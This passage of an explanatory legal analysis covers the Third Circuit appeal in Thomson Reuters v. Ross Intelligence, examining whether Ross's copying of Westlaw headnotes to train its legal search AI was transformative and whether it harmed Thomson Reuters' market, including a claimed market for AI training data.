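Ross argued that its copying benefited the public. Its lawyers said Ross had increased access to justice and sparked innovation, and warned that otherwise "copyright law will halt AI development". Davies told the panel that Ross had been working ten years earlier with the same technology that is changing the world today. He said that copyright exists to promote progress and that the court should recognize what Ross had done.

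Means and colleagues replied that the case involved two AI companies and that AI had continued to develop rapidly since Bibas's ruling. They saw no evidence that innovators must copy Westlaw. Cendali called Ross a latecomer because Lexis too had an AI product in 2010. On access to justice, her side responded that the opinions are already free to read and that Ross sold its service. According to Montgomery-Reeves, Ross had advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's, so it is hard to present the company as a cheap alternative for people who could not afford Westlaw. A better search tool could still have helped lawyers, and indirectly their clients, but Ross could have offered one without the headnotes.

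Ross's claim about national security had the least to do with legal research. In March 2026 Ross sent the judges a letter about new court filings by Anthropic in a dispute with the Defense Department. Ross argued that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models that need training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Means and colleagues had already written in their brief that nothing in the record supported this claim and that Ross's product had nothing to do with national security. Ross also pointed the court to a 2026 statement by the Justice Department. Thomson Reuters told the judges that the statement did not support Ross's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. These arguments concern AI training in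 general and do little to explain why Ross had to copy Westlaw's headnotes.

### The appellate ruling and its reach

The panel sided with Cendali on factor one. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's framing made the appeal seem to be about the future of legal AI, but that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". The last phrase echoes *Warhol* and is more cautious than the claim by Means and colleagues that the purposes were identical. The purposes did not have to be identical. Once the court found them highly similar and the use commercial, Ross needed another justification for its copying, which was difficult to provide because the judicial opinions were freely available.

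The judges described Ross's system as non-generative, as Bibas had. Montgomery-Reeves wrote in her account of the facts that it "would not create any new expression". Even so, copyright lawyers expect litigants in pending AI cases to test the reach of the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, titled his commentary *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

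Critics think the reasoning is mistaken and that other courts should not extend it. The Authors Alliance said that the panel had done "a disservice to fair use". The law professor Matthew Sag had earlier criticized the trial ruling, writing in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that an opinion that "barely engages with the relevant caselaw" would not change fair use law overnight. He allowed that Bibas's finding on market harm might be reasonable, given that Ross set out to compete with Westlaw. An appeals court has since affirmed the result, so AI developers can take less comfort from Sag's prediction.

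Madigan's warning is most persuasive for generative products that serve the same purpose as the works they were trained on. Suppose a company trained a chatbot on Westlaw's headnotes and sold it to lawyers as a research tool. The chatbot would write its own sentences, which Ross's engine never did, but lawyers would use it for the same purpose as the headnotes. A developer that trained a general-purpose model on novels would have a stronger fair use argument, because people use such a model for many tasks they couldn't use a novel for.

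## Did Ross harm a market that belongs to Thomson Reuters?

Means and colleagues began their fair use argument with factor four, the effect of the use on the copyrighted work's market or value. They relied on *Harper & Row*, in which the Supreme Court called this the most important factor. Ford's publisher had sold *Time* the right to print the first excerpts from his memoir. After *The Nation* published its article, *Time* canceled its own article and refused to pay the remaining $12,500, so the Court had evidence of a lost sale.

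The ranking is less settled than the quotation makes it sound. Nine years later, in *Campbell*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh all four factors together. Sag noted that Bibas had repeated the line from *Harper & Row* without qualification. Starting with factor four still suited Thomson Reuters. Cendali told the appeal judges that she knew of no case in which a copier had lost on factors one and four and still won. Restrepo also started with factor four, interrupting Davies's opening remarks to ask about it.

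In 2023 Bibas left factor four to a jury because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters meant to license its headnotes for AI training and whether Ross competed with Westlaw, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. By 2025 he thought Ross had produced too little evidence on either point, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains. Cendali's side defended his ruling by arguing that Ross had deprived Thomson Reuters of customers, exclusive use of its own material and license fees.

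### Lost customers

Ross's marketing was the plainest evidence. An advertisement headed "ROSS or Westlaw?" described Westlaw's customers as stuck in years-long contracts and offered them a subscription from $69 a month that they could cancel at any time. Thomson Reuters' *Appellee’s Briefing Regarding American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) also cited testimony by Ross's chief executive that some customers had switched from Westlaw to Ross. Ross's *Supplemental Brief for Defendant-Appellant* (2026) maintained that no "known" subscribers had done so. The appeal judges did not accept this, and Montgomery-Reeves wrote that some law firms had switched.

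The amount of business Westlaw lost is not public. The public version of the main brief blacks out a passage about Ross's plans, and Cendali told the judges she could not discuss all the documents in open court. When Restrepo asked for her best evidence of harm, she cited the advertising and Ross's admission that it had taken customers, but gave no figure for lost revenue.

Davies agreed that Ross was "a direct competitor, and that's great". He said the Copyright Act does not exist to suppress rivals. But he argued that the judges should look at a different market. The statute refers to the market for the copyrighted work, which in his view was the headnote, and nobody buys a headnote by itself.

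Means and colleagues replied that Thomson Reuters had registered Westlaw as the work and that customers pay for headnotes through their subscriptions. They compared this to *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), in which the Ninth Circuit considered how copying songs affected sales of CDs. This is a good answer to Davies's definition, because if only separate sales counted, a publisher that sold its work in a bundle could never show harm to it. Ross's lawyers later claimed that Thomson Reuters had conceded there was no harm in the market for headnotes, citing a footnote in the main brief. The footnote says only that the lack of a separate market "does not matter because the content is licensed through Westlaw".

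Bove raised a different problem, telling Cendali that the competition "seems a little disconnected from the use that we're talking about". Napster's users got the songs, but a lawyer who left Westlaw for Ross did not get Westlaw's headnotes. Davies pointed out that Ross's advertisements did not mention headnotes. Customers might have moved because of low prices or better search results.

Cendali's other arguments widen this gap. Her side had insisted that Ross could have written its own training questions from the opinions. If so, Thomson Reuters could have faced much the same competitor without any copying, though probably later and after Ross had spent more money. So the argument that helped her show Ross did not need to copy also makes it harder to blame the copying for all the lost business. She answered Bove by returning to Ross's marketing and the customers who switched, which, she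 said, "alone is enough for us to win".

In writing, Means and colleagues had addressed the gap with *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), in which authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, wrote that such training might harm the market for the books by enabling the rapid creation of competing works, "even if those works aren't themselves infringing". That supports the view that a product can do harm without containing any of the copied text. But Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced meaningful evidence of such harm, and he had in mind a flood of machine-written books, whereas Ross's engine wrote nothing. It competed with Westlaw more directly than Meta did with novelists, but the headnotes' part in that competition was harder to isolate.

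Montgomery-Reeves raised a Third Circuit precedent, *Video Pipeline v. Buena Vista* (2003), in which a company had made short previews from Disney's films and supplied them to websites that sold videos. Disney did not sell its trailers separately either, Montgomery-Reeves said, but it used them to attract people to its website, and the court found that the rival previews reduced the trailers' value. Cendali agreed that the case applied and added that a copy need not be a perfect substitute to cause harm. Davies answered that the company had reproduced Disney's material for the public, while Ross's customers saw only judicial opinions. *Video Pipeline* refutes the argument that a work has no market unless people buy it separately, but Davies's distinction still holds because Ross's customers never read the headnotes.

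### Lost exclusivity

Factor four covers the work's "value" as well as its market, and Cendali's side used that word to argue for a second harm, that Ross's copying had ended Thomson Reuters's exclusive use of the headnotes to train its own search tools. Means and colleagues wrote that their client had wanted both an unmatched algorithm and the freedom to choose when to enter the AI market. They added that Ross itself had recognized the advantage of exclusivity after buying the Bulk Memos, but the details are blacked out.

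Their precedents concern more familiar kinds of copying. *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020) involved a mash-up of *Star Trek* and *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The Ninth Circuit held that the book was not a parody and recognized the Seuss estate's interest in deciding which adaptations to allow and when. In *Monge v. Maya Magazines* (2012), the same court found that a gossip magazine had severely reduced the value of photographs of a celebrity couple's secret wedding by publishing them first.

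Davies again dismissed Westlaw's AI as an old algorithm that only linked headnotes to one another. When Montgomery-Reeves asked whether Westlaw now had an AI search engine, Davies said it did, but that Thomson Reuters had spent a lot of money to get the technology from another company. If he was right, the headnotes were worth less to Thomson Reuters as training data than Cendali suggested. But a copyright owner doesn't have to use the latest technology to have an interest in its own material, and Bove noted some evidence that Thomson Reuters had been trying to do similar things.

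The exclusivity argument has a weakness regardless of the algorithm's age. Every infringement ends an owner's exclusivity in some sense, so a judge needs a reason to think the work lost value. Wedding photographs, for example, lose value once the public has seen them, because magazines will pay less for them. But Ross's copying did not prevent Thomson Reuters from training on its headnotes or make that training less effective. It could reduce the headnotes' value mainly by giving a rival a comparable product, which is largely the same harm as losing customers.

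### Lost fees for training data

Bibas went further in his 2025 ruling, writing that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own tools on the headnotes, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025). On this view, Ross caused harm by not paying for a license to train, even if no customer left Westlaw.

Means and colleagues argued that such a market already existed and would probably grow. They started with Ross's payment to LegalEase for the Bulk Memos, which they treated as proof that the material had a price. They then gave five further grounds:

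- Markets already existed for other kinds of content used to train AI, according to their AI expert, Jonathan Krein.
- Ross's market expert, Alan Cox, had made an admission on the subject, most of which is blacked out.
- Thomson Reuters had trained its own algorithm on the material, which showed that it was useful for training.
- Other legal research companies used AI and were potential customers.
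- Ross had recognized that other companies would want the material.

The payment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covered the labor of LegalEase's contractors, who wrote the questions and found and graded the answers, as well as anything derived from Westlaw. Davies stressed that a memo needed wrong answers, which no headnote supplied. Three of the five grounds concern the usefulness of the material or the demand for it, and demand does not make a market if the owner won't sell. The sales of other content are better evidence that companies will pay for training data. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, even called the licensing market for AI training data "established".

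Davies objected that this kind of argument is circular, because the owner of a work can always say it would have charged for a new use, and "every fair use" would then cause a loss. He said Ross was the only company that had used headnotes to train AI in this way. In *Campbell*, for example, a songwriter could have charged the rap group for a license, but if the missing fee counted as harm, factor four would weigh against every unlicensed parody.

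Means and colleagues answered that judges count lost licensing fees only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. They cited *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997), a case about a poster of an artist's quilt that appeared on the set of a television comedy. This limit excludes fanciful markets but is still partly circular, because whether a market is likely to develop depends partly on what judges decide. Companies that expect to lose a fair use case will buy licenses, and copyright owners can then cite those licenses as proof of a market. Whether a market would develop was especially uncertain for headnotes, since no competitor had bought a license to train on them.

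Ross attributed this to Thomson Reuters's policy of not licensing its content to competitors, and argued that the company had made no attempt to enter the training market. Means and colleagues replied that a copyright owner may wait to enter a market. They relied on *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), about a book of trivia questions on the television series *Seinfeld*. The show's producer had little interest in publishing such books, but the Second Circuit held that this did not leave others free to do so. Means and colleagues acknowledged that the Third Circuit had not expressly decided the issue, and cited decisions from three other appeals courts in support.

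These decisions protect an owner who has not yet chosen to exploit a market. They fit less well if Thomson Reuters would never have licensed headnotes to the companies most likely to want them. In that case Ross's copying did not cost it a fee, because it would have refused to grant a license. Refusing makes business sense because it keeps competitors from using the material, but that supports a claim of lost exclusivity rather than lost fees. Thomson Reuters could keep the headnotes to itself or sell access to rivals, but it could hardly have earned the full value of both. Means and colleagues partly avoided this conflict by writing that their client had declined to license competitors "at that time", which left room for licensing later.

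Two judges in generative AI cases had already rejected claims for lost training fees. In *Bartz*, Alsup accepted that a market for licensing books to train AI might develop, but held that copyright did not entitle the authors to it. Chhabria agreed in *Kadrey*, though he criticized other parts of Alsup's analysis of market harm. He reasoned that lost fees for a transformative use cannot count, because otherwise factor four would favor the owner in every case. The US Copyright Office disagreed in its 2025 report on generative AI training, which does not bind judges. It considered lost licensing revenue relevant where licenses are available or likely to be feasible, but accepted that there may be no market to harm where obstacles to licensing can't be overcome.

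*Kadrey* weakens Cendali's argument less than it might because Chhabria's rule covers only transformative uses. If Ross's use was not transformative, the rule does not exclude the licensing fees Ross didn't pay. But the licensing argument then depends on factor one. It adds little in a case like Ross's, where the copier was also a commercial competitor, and would matter much more against a developer whose product does not replace the works. Just before the oral argument, Jahner (2026) observed in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the judges' analysis of market harm could affect the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, although Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner than those companies did.

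### If everyone copied headnotes

*Campbell* also requires judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Cendali told the panel that this was "not a damages analysis" and that the judges should ask what would follow if "everybody and his brother" could copy headnotes. She said Thomson Reuters would have less reason to employ editors, since competitors could use the editors' work for free. Means and colleagues made the same argument about licenses, asking why anyone would pay for training material that every rival could take.

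The argument about incentives helped Thomson Reuters more than the evidence about individual customers did. Ross had closed its platform in 2021, so its sales were a poor measure of what widespread copying would do. The incentive argument also addresses Bove's concern about the missing connection. Even if copied headnotes never reach a customer, a rival that gets them free avoids the cost of legal editing and can charge less than a publisher that pays for it.

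Ross's lawyers responded that such copying would "[o]bviously not" reduce Thomson Reuters's motivation to create new works. They had a better argument available. Lawyers also read headnotes, and an engine that shows only opinions does not replace that part of Westlaw, so Thomson Reuters would still have some reason to pay editors. Nobody at oral argument estimated how strong that reason would be.

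### *UpCodes* and the burden of proof

The dispute over missing figures made the burden of proof important, and the Third Circuit's decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes* gave both sides new arguments. ChatGPT Is Eating the World recounts that UpCodes, a start-up, had put ten technical standards for steel and aluminum on its website, including their explanatory notes. The American Society for Testing and Materials, which publishes the standards, had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying before trial. The Third Circuit therefore decided on 7 April 2026 only that UpCodes would probably succeed with its fair use defense. Twenty days later, it ordered Thomson Reuters and Ross to explain, in up to seven pages each, how the decision affected their appeal.

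Ross's lawyers thought *UpCodes* required the court to reverse Bibas. As they read it, the relevant market was for the copied works, not the platforms that carried them, and harm had to be significant and supported by the record. They complained that Bibas had inferred harm from Ross's intention to compete. The comparison with sales of standards has the same problem as Davies's definition of the market, because ASTM sold standards and nobody sells headnotes separately.

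In its response, Thomson Reuters emphasized that the *UpCodes* judges had seen little evidence of harm. It was unclear whether ASTM's subscribers were canceling in favor of UpCodes, and many of the standards were outdated, which cast doubt on the strength of their market. But in Ross's case, discovery (when each side must hand over evidence) was complete, and Ross's own chief executive had testified about customers who switched. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* likewise called *UpCodes* a possible "double-edged sword" for Ross.

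*UpCodes* also confirmed that the party claiming fair use will struggle to prove it without favorable market evidence. Ross's opening brief had put the burden on Thomson Reuters, but when Bove pressed Davies at oral argument, Davies conceded: "It's ours. Yes." He then asked how Ross could be expected to prove anything about Westlaw's subscriber numbers. He said the record showed customers leaving Ross and returning to Westlaw, and that Thomson Reuters owed the court "real numbers" instead of anecdotes and advertisements.

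His complaint has some merit, since Thomson Reuters knew its own sales better than anyone, but Ross could have demanded the figures during discovery. The returning customers do not help Ross much either, because a subscriber who left and came back may have stopped paying for Westlaw in the meantime. When questioning Cendali, Bove doubted that Ross had a burden on which markets count, since that is a question of law. But he agreed that once the court had settled that question, somebody had to bear the burden on the evidence. Cendali therefore could not establish a training-data market merely by pointing out that Ross had failed to disprove one.

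### The appellate ruling on factor four

Factor four did not help Ross on appeal. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's executives had hoped Ross would be a substitute for Westlaw, and she gave its aim of competing directly as one reason its use was not fair. Cendali had put this substitution argument first at the hearing. Copyright owners who quote the statement that an effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough" are quoting Bibas's 2025 ruling as the trial judge.
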